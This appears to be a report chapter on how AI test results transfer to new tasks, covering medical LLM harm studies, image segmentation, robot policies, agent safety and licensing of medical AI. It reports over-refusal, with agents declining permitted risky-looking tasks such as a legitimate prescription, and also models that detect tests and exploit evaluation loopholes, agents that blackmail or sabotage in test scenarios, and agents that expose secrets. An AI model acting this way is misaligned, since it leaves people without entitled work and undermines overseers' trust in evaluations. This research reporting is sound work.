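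Spread can be calculated only from many cases, but a doctor usually asks about one patient. For a single case, the available signal is how close the prediction is to 0 or 1. More extreme predictions were more often correct, even though the probabilities were badly calibrated and tended to be consistently too high or too low for a given task. This signal was strongest on tasks the model did well and no better than guessing on some others. A system that hands uncertain cases to a person may therefore work worst on the tasks where its users most need it to.

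### Examination scores and clinical harm

Language models have passed medical licensing examinations for years. Bielick and colleagues note that GPT-4 answered 80–90% of questions correctly across all steps of the US examination. They contrast this with a study that gave general-purpose models 2,400 real patient cases. The models could not reliably order appropriate diagnostic tests or keep following instructions over a long period, and their output changed with the format of the prompt. The study is dated because it used models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation, but Bielick and colleagues expected the failures to persist in larger models.

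Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. These are closer to run-time tasks than exam questions are, because a doctor wrote each one about a real patient and often left things out. The researchers changed details to protect patients' privacy, and specialists added some missing information. The final set had ten cases from each of ten specialties.

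For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, for a total of 4,249 options. Three physicians rated whether each option's benefits outweighed its harms and how serious the harm would be if a doctor made the wrong choice. A model could therefore cause harm by recommending something dangerous or omitting something necessary.

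Across 31 models, the share of cases with at least one severely harmful error ranged from about 9% to 22%. Omissions made up 77% of the severe errors, so a test that checked only the accuracy of the models' statements would have missed most of them. Every model still did better than a policy of recommending only reassurance, which caused severe harm in about 29% of cases.

Wu and colleagues then compared the models' results with their scores on five standard benchmarks. Safety, their measure of avoided harm, had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Squaring these correlations shows that each benchmark accounted for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. Safety's correlation with MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, was not statistically significant.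 No benchmark had a significant correlation with completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended everything important.

MedQA scores did not correlate with safety, but medical knowledge may still matter to it. Most recent models score close to the maximum on such exams, so their scores differ too little to explain differences in safety. For the same reason, a hospital can no longer use an exam score to choose between two good models.

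A hospital can use a correlation across models to judge whether the model with the better exam score is likely to be the safer one, which is also a different question from the one Ren and colleagues studied. The hospital can't use the correlation to estimate how often that model will cause harm. Even if the scores were perfectly correlated across a set of models, the best model could answer 98% of exam questions correctly and make a severe error in one consultation in ten.

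In a 2026 update, Wu and colleagues added ten variations of each case, changing details that specialists judged irrelevant to the right recommendation. Results on variations of the same case were strongly related (intraclass correlation 0.5 to 0.85). By the design-effect formula, the 1,100 items therefore carry about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones. This suggests that results on a tested case transfer well to other versions of it, but that those versions provide little information about a different case.

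One example in the update shows how much can depend on a single judgment. A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the drug again, more slowly and with other medicines to reduce the reaction. Gemini's plan is fluent and detailed, and a busy doctor could easily accept it.

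These rates measure potential harm, since no patient received the advice. The automatic grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the model implied it without stating it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes using a panel of models to grade medical answers for harm, cites a later NOHARM figure of up to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. This suggests that severe errors had not disappeared, but the higher maximum is not evidence that models became more dangerous, because the systems tested had changed.

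### Outlining structures that were absent from training

Medical imaging gives a cleaner test of transfer, because researchers know which structures they used in training. Segmentation software marks the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that belong to an organ or tumour, which helps doctors plan radiotherapy, for example. Older programs outline a fixed list of structures. *VoxTell* (Rokuss, Langenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that instead accepts a typed description of what to outline.

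They trained VoxTell on more than 62,000 scans covering 1,087 structures and diseases, and tested it on data sets that they had not used in training. They scored each outline with the Dice coefficient. If *A* is the set of voxels the system marked and *B* is the set an expert marked, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice scores here run from 0 to 100. If the two outlines are the same size, a score of 26 means that only 26% of each lies inside the other.

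| What the user asked for | Scan | In training? | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs and airways | CT | Yes | 90 |
| Brain metastases | MRI | Yes | 48 |
| Breast cancer | PET | Yes, but on other scan types | 72 |
| Pancreatic tumour | MRI | Yes, but on other scan types | 36 |
| Oesophageal tumour | CT | No | 69 |
| Sarcoma | MRI | No | 40 |
| Bladder cancer | MRI | No | 26 |

VoxTell's average score across 11 data sets of familiar structures was 71. It scored far lower on two of the three unfamiliar tumour types, but almost as high on the third, oesophageal tumours, where it did better than on the familiar brain metastases. So whether a structure appeared in training is only a rough guide to how well the system will outline it. Rokuss and colleagues describe the successes as interpolation, in which the system combines what it learned from related structures. They also found that it struggled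 on knee scans, which contained structures entirely absent from its training. The training data included few scans of that region.

VoxTell performed much better on unfamiliar wording than on unfamiliar anatomy. Its results stayed stable when the researchers used synonyms, rephrased a request or misspelled it. It also scored 50 on lung tumours described in whole sentences from radiology reports, while three other systems scored between 0 and 8, although all three had been trained on lung tumours. An evaluator who tested only new phrasings of familiar requests would therefore overestimate how well VoxTell handles new requests in general.

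The ranking of systems didn't reliably stay the same on new tasks either. SAT, the second-best system on familiar structures, averaged 51 there but scored 0 on oesophageal tumours. SegVol averaged 30 on the familiar structures and scored 32 on the same tumours. A hospital choosing between the two by their average scores would have picked SAT, the worse system for these tumours.

### When patients put the question

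In most tests, researchers write the request and include everything the model needs. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when members of the public write the request instead. The study gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

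The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was just as good at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

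The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. Second, participants often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at choosing among them.

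Small differences in wording also changed the advice people got. Two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found the scores largely unrelated to how participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient, a common way to test medical chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was unrelated to how hard it was for people when naming conditions,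 and only weakly related when choosing the level of care.

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and the three models are now well out of date. A newer model might ask better questions when a patient leaves something out. The 2026 update of NOHARM includes a partial successor, a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. But many made little use of it, and they often left out appropriate recommendations it had given them. If they had adopted all its suggestions, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

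The two studies differ in their users, models and tasks, so they don't show which difference explains the better result. The physicians could describe a case properly, which removes much of the first problem that Bean and colleagues found, but the second problem remained. Evaluators therefore need to test the hospital assistant by having the doctors who will use it type requests in their own words.

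### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A robot can pass a test without using the instruction. The widely used LIBERO robotics benchmark allows this because its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where objects start. If salad dressing is always the target in one scene, a robot can learn to reach for it whenever it sees that scene.

LIBERO-PRO (Zhou et al., 2025) tested three robot policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard benchmark. When the objects were moved or the task was changed slightly, success fell to nearly zero. The best result the paper highlights is 38%, for π0.5 on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two scored 0. In one demonstration, a robot that had learned to fetch the salad dressing made almost the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".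 In another, a robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

In October 2026, Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran a more precise test on π0.5 and newer policies (*Encoded but Not in Control*). They left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, which was visible and within reach. The table shows how often each policy clearly tried to approach or handle the requested object, and how often it went for the object that training had linked to the scene.

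| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Went for usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

All four policies succeeded in at least 98% of simulated trials with the usual instructions. Each scene held six objects. If a user were equally likely to ask for any of them, the policies would succeed an estimated 17% to 26% of the time, based on their success rates for the usual object and the five others. A robot that always fetched the usual object would succeed about 17% of the time.

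Success on a familiar task is little evidence that a robot follows instructions. An evaluator might start out thinking that a robot is equally likely to follow instructions or to respond only to the scene. If both kinds of robot succeed 98% of the time on the familiar task, no number of successes on it should change that estimate. But if the first kind succeeds 95% of the time when the instruction names a different object, and the second kind 1%, then one success on that test makes it 95 times as likely that the robot follows instructions as that it responds only to the scene.

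Language did affect the policies' behavior, although the demonstration with "xxx" might suggest otherwise. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98% to 65% on tasks where each scene had its own target, and from 98% to 12% on a group of tasks that shared a single scene. Only the instruction distinguishes the tasks in that group, so training had encouraged the policy to use it.

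Jiang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the requested object from the internal activity of two of the policies, and the classifiers were almost always right. The networks contained the information about the new target, but it did not determine what the robot did. A developer therefore can't show that a robot will act on an instruction just by showing that it represents the instruction correctly. For example, a robot asked for the empty bottle on a laboratory bench might encode "empty bottle" and still pick up the solvent.

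In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) measured a robot's ability to grasp separately from its ability to choose the right object. They trained SmolVLA, a small robot policy, to pick up one of five objects in simulation. Each object appeared in three of five regions of the table during training and in the other two only during the test, so the policy had seen every object and every region but not every pairing. It grasped the right object in 44% of trials with familiar pairings and in none with new ones. It grasped any object, right or wrong, in 57% of trials with familiar pairings and 31% with new ones, so its ability to grasp held up better than its ability to choose the right object.

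They also spread the objects over larger areas and retrained the policy each time. SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of trials when objects stayed close to their usual places and in 2% when they could be anywhere on the table. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations did not help SmolVLA in the hardest setting. The larger model π0.5 improved slightly with the added data, but its success rate also remained low.

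### What predicts good transfer

Good performance on one task is only weak evidence that a system will do well on another task on the same subject. Questions about the same patients can differ greatly in difficulty, and a model that knows medicine very well can still leave out a necessary test. Performance seems to carry over better when the new task requires the same operation on similar material, as when VoxTell outlines a tumour that resembles those it has seen, or when only the wording changes. It is more likely to carry over poorly when the task combines familiar parts in a new way, involves material that was scarce in training, or requires the system to get missing information from the user. These patterns are an interpretation of a few studies in different fields, and nobody has tested them across all of those fields.

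Evaluators can at least check whether a test result depends on the ability they care about. Jiang and colleagues did this by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same. A similar check for a medical model is to remove information it should need. Bielick and colleagues describe a study in which leading models still gave correct answers after researchers removed critical inputs, so the original scores partly measured something else. A model may also score well because it has memorised the answers. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on the published part of NOHARM, it scored almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the ones they had kept private. None of the models they were evaluating showed this pattern.

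A hospital can also measure transfer for its own assistant. If it has tested 100 kinds of request, it can set aside one kind at a time, predict the assistant's success on it from the results on the other 99, and compare the prediction with the actual result. The typical error shows how much to trust predictions about new kinds of request, provided that they resemble the tested kinds about as much as the tested kinds resemble each other. Kinds of request that nobody anticipated may well resemble the tested ones less.

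Stronger models do better on new tasks on average, but their results may not be easier to predict. Suppose a company gives its AI agents two kinds of task equally often. An old model succeeds at 30% of the first kind and 20% of the second, and a new model succeeds at 80% and 20%. The average success rate doubles from 25% to 50%, but the rate on the first kind is now a much worse guide to the rate on the second.

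The evidence on whether stronger models are more predictable is mixed. GPT-4o, the strongest model that Ren and colleagues tested, had the highest average and was the best at predicting its own performance. But Wu and colleagues found that neither the age or size of a model nor its ability to reason at length predicted how safe its recommendations were. In robotics, the 2026 policies that Jiang and colleagues tested followed a changed instruction even less often than π0.5 did.

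A high enough average success rate limits how much the rate can vary between kinds of task, because no rate can exceed 100%. If a system succeeds 97% of the time on average across all kinds of task, its success rate can be below half on at most 6% of kinds, though it could still fail every time on up to 3% of them. An average of 50% sets almost no such limit. This reasoning applies only if the average comes from a representative sample of tasks, including kinds that the developer did not choose.

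More capable models may also make test results harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. It reports that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A system that behaves differently when it detects a test could produce misleading results even on thoroughly tested tasks.

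## Why safe behaviour carries over less well than ability

Most of the transfer results so far show whether a system can do a new task, but not whether it does any harm on the way. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that did the tested tasks safely and can do a new one often fails to do the new one safely. They argue that weak training is only part of the reason, because how to do a task safely can depend on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

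Their work is about agents, systems that act through motors or software tools instead of only giving answers. The hospital assistant becomes an agent once it can draft orders or send messages.

### Avoiding risks and handling them

Slutzky and colleagues divide safety into two parts. One is *risk avoidance*, which means the agent must keep xₜ, the state of the world at step *t*, out of a given set of states that it knows are forbidden. For example, a laboratory robot might have to keep its arm out of the space around a flask.

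*Risk handling* means coping when something goes wrong anyway. The environment may depart from its usual behaviour in any of a set of ways, and the agent must not lose much expected reward in any of them. For example, a drone has to hold its course in a gust of wind, and an office agent has to cope with a phishing email.

The hospital assistant needs both. It should never send an order without a doctor's signature, and it should notice when a patient's record contains someone else's blood result.

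### Why safe actions can be more sensitive to the task

An agent's *controller* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Different tasks need different controllers, so the controller is a function of the task. Training supplies the right controller for some tasks, and the agent has to work out the others, which is easier when similar tasks need similar controllers.

Safety can break that pattern. Suppose a robot has to carry a bottle to one of two bins side by side. If it ignores everything else on the bench, its paths to the two bins are almost the same. But if a flask stands in front of the bins, the shortest safe path may pass left of the flask for the left bin and right of it for the right bin. A few centimetres' difference in the target then changes the whole movement.

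Mathematicians measure this sensitivity with a *Lipschitz constant*. If K(θ) is the controller for task θ, the constant is the smallest number *L* for which

‖K(θ₁) − K(θ₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

holds for every pair of tasks, where the double bars measure distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new task lies at a distance of 0.1 from a training task. If the constant is 2, the right controllers for the two tasks differ by at most 0.2. If it is 10, they can differ by up to 1.0. To bring the limit back to 0.2, the developer would need a training task five times as close to the new one. If three numbers describe a task, covering the task space that densely takes about 5³, or 125, times as many training tasks.

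The constant gives only an upper bound, so a large one does not prove that the agent will make an error.

### A theorem about linear control

Slutzky and colleagues prove their main result for a simple kind of system, whose state changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

where *u* is the agent's action and *w* is a disturbance. The agent should keep the state near zero without much effort. A matrix *Q* sets the penalty for each kind of deviation and defines the task, while a fixed matrix *R* sets the penalty for effort. The ordinary controller minimises the average penalty when disturbances are random. The robust controller minimises the penalty under the worst disturbances of a limited total size, which is a form of risk handling. The theorem doesn't cover risk avoidance.

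In an invented example, the only number to control is a cart's displacement from its mark. The cart rolls halfway back by itself at every step, and the penalty for effort is 1. When the penalty for displacement is 0, both the ordinary and the robust controller do nothing. When it rises to 0.1, the ordinary controller corrects about 6% of the displacement at each step and the robust controller corrects 20%. The robust controller has to respond more strongly to the same change of task because the worst disturbance keeps pushing the same way, whereas random knocks partly cancel out.

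The theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the two controllers:

L(robust) ≥ c · L(ordinary), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)]

‖A‖ measures how much of a deviation persists from one step to the next, ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how light the penalty on effort can be. α, which lies between 0 and 1, is high if one direction of movement comes close to having the most persistent deviations, the strongest response to actions and the lightest penalty on correction.

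The proof needs three conditions:

- ‖A‖ must be small enough that the system settles quickly by itself.
- *A*, *B* and *D* must be symmetric and must commute with one another and with *R*, which lets the problem split into separate one-number problems like the cart.
- In a direction that determines α, deviations must persist at least a little and disturbances must have some effect.

Even then, the factor *c* can be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that the robust controller is more sensitive. In one set of simulations, where ‖B‖ was 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ was 1 and α was 0.9, the formula gives a *c* of about 4.9 if ‖A‖ is 0.05, but only 0.8 if ‖A‖ is 0.3. The estimated constant in the simulations was still consistently larger for the robust controller, including in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

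A larger constant doesn't necessarily make a controller hard to learn. In the cart example, the robust correction is twice the penalty until it reaches 50%, and a student could learn that from a few examples. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they use the constant as a stand-in for errors on new tasks and rely on earlier research to connect the two.

### Three experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

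The researchers therefore also measured errors directly. In each experiment, a student model learned to copy a teacher, a method called imitation learning. One teacher did the tasks safely and another ignored safety. The researchers compared each student's actions with its own teacher's, on both training tasks and new ones. They compared actions rather than rewards because safety rules change how much reward an agent can get.

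The linear control experiment used the kind of system the theorem covers, with ten numbers to control. In another experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target. It trained on 30 targets and was tested on ten new ones. The safe teacher either avoided 25 forbidden cubes or withstood a force of up to 20% of the quadcopter's weight.

The last experiment used a version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion parameters as an agent for customer-management software. The agent learned 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account from a name and an email address, and was tested on six new ones. The teacher model, GPT-5.2, was used with or without a list of safety rules. For example, the rules required the agent to give a warning before saving personal data or entering a due date earlier than the start date.

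| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Robust | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids risks | 0.6 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Handles risks | 0.7 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer management | Ignores safety | 15.8% | 16.9% |

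For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, scaled so that 10,000 means a difference as large as the action itself. For customer management, it is the percentage of the student's actions that differed from the teacher's.

The students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the error with a safe teacher was about 120 times as large in linear control, six to eight times as large for the quadcopter, and 1.5 times as large for customer management.

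The customer-management agent is the most similar to the hospital assistant, but its result is the easiest to question. An action counted as correct only if its text matched the teacher's exactly, so a sensible warning in different words would count as an error. On the same tasks, the safe teacher took 2,673 actions and the other teacher took 2,349. About 12% of the safe teacher's actions were therefore extra, and many of these were presumably warnings, so differences in wording could account for part of the nine-point gap. The student also had to infer the safety rules from examples, whereas a company would probably write them into the agent's instructions.

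None of the reported results measures harm. A quadcopter can depart from its teacher's path and stay well clear of the cubes, or depart from it slightly and hit one. The students were also small models that learned only by imitation, whereas developers also train agents by trial and error. The experiments make it plausible that safety is harder to carry over than ability, but the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to those in current large models.

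### Agents with ordinary requests

Larger models have also behaved unsafely when users asked for ordinary things. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on seven models on 356 tasks in a sealed-off computer with a real browser, file system and command line. Even when the user meant no harm, the agents acted unsafely in 50% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model. GPT-4o, for example, completed a task by writing a secret access key directly into a program's code, which exposed the key.

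Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in about 30% of tasks where the user had a malicious aim, but in 86% of those where the user's aim was harmless. It had apparently learned to refuse openly harmful requests, but not to avoid dangerous shortcuts when carrying out harmless ones.

These rates cover only runs in which the agent reached the danger. Between 35% and 49% of runs failed earlier, often because the agent couldn't log in or navigate a website, so an incompetent agent can look safe. Claude Sonnet 4 failed early in about 40% of runs and acted unsafely in 49% of the rest, or about 30% of all runs. If a more capable version always reached the danger and was no more careful, it would act unsafely in 49% of all runs.

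The true rates may be higher, because a language model graded the runs. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, human experts judged 72% unsafe, while the grader, GPT-4.1, judged only 36% unsafe. But the researchers designed the tasks to contain dangers, so the rates don't estimate how often everyday use goes wrong. They also don't isolate how well safe behaviour carries over to new tasks, because outsiders don't know which tasks the models trained on.

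In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how safety changes when training improves ability. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to operate a desktop computer by showing it successful runs. Its success rate on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, rose from 41.8% to 49.0%. They tested safety with OS-BLIND, from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), in which every instruction is harmless and the danger appears only as the agent works. The model avoided the harmful outcome in 5.0% of runs before training and in only 6.7% after. A much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, succeeded on 73.3% of the OSWorld tasks but avoided harm in only 5.0% of the OS-BLIND runs.

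Agents may fail in this way even when the underlying model answers questions about safety correctly. In *SafePro* (2026), models could identify unsafe professional tasks when asked about them directly, but struggled to do so when they worked as agents. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models which followed every rule in text could start taking high-risk actions once they had working tools for financial transactions, even with the same prompts and policies. A model's answers to questions about safety are therefore weak evidence of what it will do as an agent.

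### How refusal can look like safety

The difficulty that Slutzky and colleagues describe arises only when an agent has to be both safe and useful. An agent that refuses everything would pass many safety tests, and its behaviour would carry over perfectly to new tasks, because its controller is the same for every task and so has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) is a test that detects needless refusals. It has four versions of each of 1,000 workflows: an ordinary task, a permitted task that looks risky, a forbidden task that looks routine, and an openly harmful one. The versions use the same tools and similar steps, so a system that can do the ordinary task should be able to do the risky-looking one too. Language models simulated the tools and graded the runs, and people checked samples of the grades. Five of the 17 systems tested show the range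 of results.

| System | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky | Blocked forbidden tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 would score almost perfectly on a test with only forbidden tasks. But in a hospital, an agent this cautious might refuse to process a legitimate opioid prescription because the request looked suspicious, leaving the patient without pain relief. Kimi K3 blocked as many forbidden tasks as GPT-5.5 while completing twice as many permitted ones, so much of GPT-5.5's caution was unnecessary.

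### Where safety training did carry over

Some safety training has worked on tasks unlike those in the training set. Kang and colleagues added 460 demonstrations in which an agent noticed a hazard and finished the task safely, and 81 in which it refused. The trained agent avoided harm in 66.3% of OS-BLIND runs, and its success rate on OSWorld stayed at about 50%. An agent trained without the 81 refusals avoided harm in only 13.0% of OS-BLIND runs. The first agent may therefore have mainly learned when to stop. The OS-BLIND score doesn't distinguish between a refusal, an accidental failure and a safe finish.

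Yang and colleagues trained an add-on model that rewrites an agent's reasoning just before each action. On workflows outside its training data, completion of permitted tasks that looked risky rose by 18.2 percentage points on average across ten systems, and blocking of forbidden tasks that looked routine rose by 5.4 points. This is good evidence of transfer, because both measures improved. However, GPT-5.5's overall safety score across the four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

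Safety has also carried over to new tools and, in part, to new robots. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a defence against malicious requests using one kind of tool. On eight other kinds, fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded. In *CrossSafe* (2026), a safety filter cut the collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on the types of robot it had trained with, and to 49.8% on a new type.

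What the training teaches seems to matter as much as how closely it resembles the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

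They then used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations involve no tools and look unlike the test. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

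Teaching a model about good behaviour doesn't always make it behave better. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to those documents, but on tests where it acted as an agent, it did no better than a model that had never seen them. The experiment left out the safety training that usually follows, so it doesn't show whether the documents would help more when combined with that training.

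Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, doubt that training can ever be enough. They argue that whether an action is safe depends on where the agent is working and what authority it has, so developers should enforce minimal permissions outside the model. The advice experiment suggests that safe behaviour learned in training can carry over more widely than they allow. But they are right about one part of the problem, because the hospital assistant cannot work out from a general principle which doctor may sign orders for which patient.

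### Giving safety its own sample of tasks

Because hazards are rare, an assistant can ignore every one of them and still have a high average success rate. If the success criterion covers only whether the job got done, ignoring hazards could even raise the assistant's score.

Evaluators therefore need a separate sample of tasks with hazards in them. They can build it from pairs. Kang and colleagues take a task with a known test of success and make a second version with the same goal and an avoidable hazard, such as a fake copy of a website. Software checks for the hazard after every step, because an agent could trigger it and then put everything back. The score is

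r = r(task) × r(safety)

where r(safety) is 1 if the agent never triggers the hazard and 0 if it does. An agent that finishes unsafely scores zero, and so does one that refuses a job it could have done safely.

For the hospital assistant, the request might be "Draft a renewal of this patient's warfarin." One patient record is ordinary, and another includes a recent blood test showing that the patient's blood already clots far too slowly, so the assistant should warn the doctor before drafting the renewal. Following *AgentBoundary*, evaluators could add a third record that contains an alarming note about a haemorrhage but gives no reason to withhold the drug, because the note concerns the patient's father. They would report safe completions, unsafe completions, needless refusals and other failures separately.

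Only runs that reach the hazard count as evidence about it. If evaluators want 300 such runs and 40% of runs fail before reaching the hazard, they need 500 attempts. They also need many kinds of hazard, because runs on records with the same abnormal blood test provide little information about how the system handles a misfiled allergy or a forged instruction.

Test hazards also lose their value once developers train on similar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it. Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Evaluators therefore have to withhold whole kinds of task and hazard from developers, and replace them when similar ones enter the training data.

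## Examining the system the way clinicians are examined

Newly licensed doctors also take on tasks that nobody tested in advance, since they will meet patients unlike any in the licensing exam. Society accepts this because they have passed exams, have practised under supervision and can lose their licences. Several groups of researchers want to license general medical AI in much the same way, and in August 2026 FDA began asking whether it should evaluate devices by *competency assessment*.

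Under this approach, a developer would not have to test every job the system might do, because evaluators would assume that a system that does well in an examination will also do well on the tasks users set later. Medical educators have studied the same assumption about doctors for half a century, and their results support it less strongly than the analogy suggests.

### A licence for software

*A clinical certification pathway for generalist medical AI systems* (Rajpurkar and Topol, *The Lancet*, 2025) proposed that general medical systems should earn a clinical certificate. Later that year, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) argued for a full licence. At the time, Congress was considering a bill that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off.

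People who favour examining AI systems the way clinicians are examined think device review fits general models badly. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises their three reasons. Device review assumes a fixed algorithm that a regulator can examine once, but developers update their models often. It assumes a narrow label, but nobody can list every use of a general model in advance. It also assumes a single manufacturer, whereas one company may build the model, another fine-tune it and others add plug-ins.

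Their model is the licensing of physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who treat patients under supervision or in collaboration with a doctor. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces the scheme. For the hospital assistant, it would work roughly like this:

1. The assistant passes technical tests of each competency it needs, a kind of national board exam.
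2. It goes through a "residency", a supervised pilot in an accredited health system.
3. It receives a licence that lists its approved functions, the patients it may be used for and its degree of autonomy.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions its own staff may use, and can withdraw them.
5. Every year, the developer reruns an updated set of tests and reports on clinical performance.
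6. A board investigates complaints. It can put the system on probation, demand a fix, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of disciplined systems.

Bressman and colleagues would ideally give overall control to a new federal board. The FDA could still assess systems before release, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

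An annual retest is better than a single review, although a provider may replace a model several times in a year. The list of approved functions is weaker because, like a declared intended use, it names tasks, and a doctor with a text box can ask for something else. A nurse practitioner is expected to notice when a patient falls outside the permitted scope and call a doctor. The assistant would also have to recognise requests outside its scope, and the licence does not give it that ability.

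Supporters of licensing disagree about what to license. CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, reports in *FDA approval for AI isn't working* that Bressman and colleagues would license the base model. An examination of the base model could miss errors caused by the software that searches a patient's record, because that software isn't part of the model. Approval by each hospital might catch some of these errors. Alon Bergman, Bob Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel also support licensing, and Penn LDI reports that they consider it most important for agents that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision. Experts quoted in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, would treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence", though they don't regard physician certification as a "literal blueprint".

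### Who would be liable

In Bressman and colleagues' scheme, liability depends on the system's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable if the system has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function. Developers would become liable, including for malpractice, when a system performs lower-risk functions with more autonomy. Dattani adds in a summary that dividing liability clearly could make it possible to insure AI systems.

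The doctor would probably ask the hospital assistant to list anticoagulant doses and flag an interaction in the same request. If listing doses is a low-risk function that the assistant performs alone, and checking interactions is a high-risk function under supervision, then the developer is responsible for a missing dose, while the doctor and the hospital are responsible for a missed warning. But the missing dose may have caused the missed warning, and a court would have to decide which error caused the harm.

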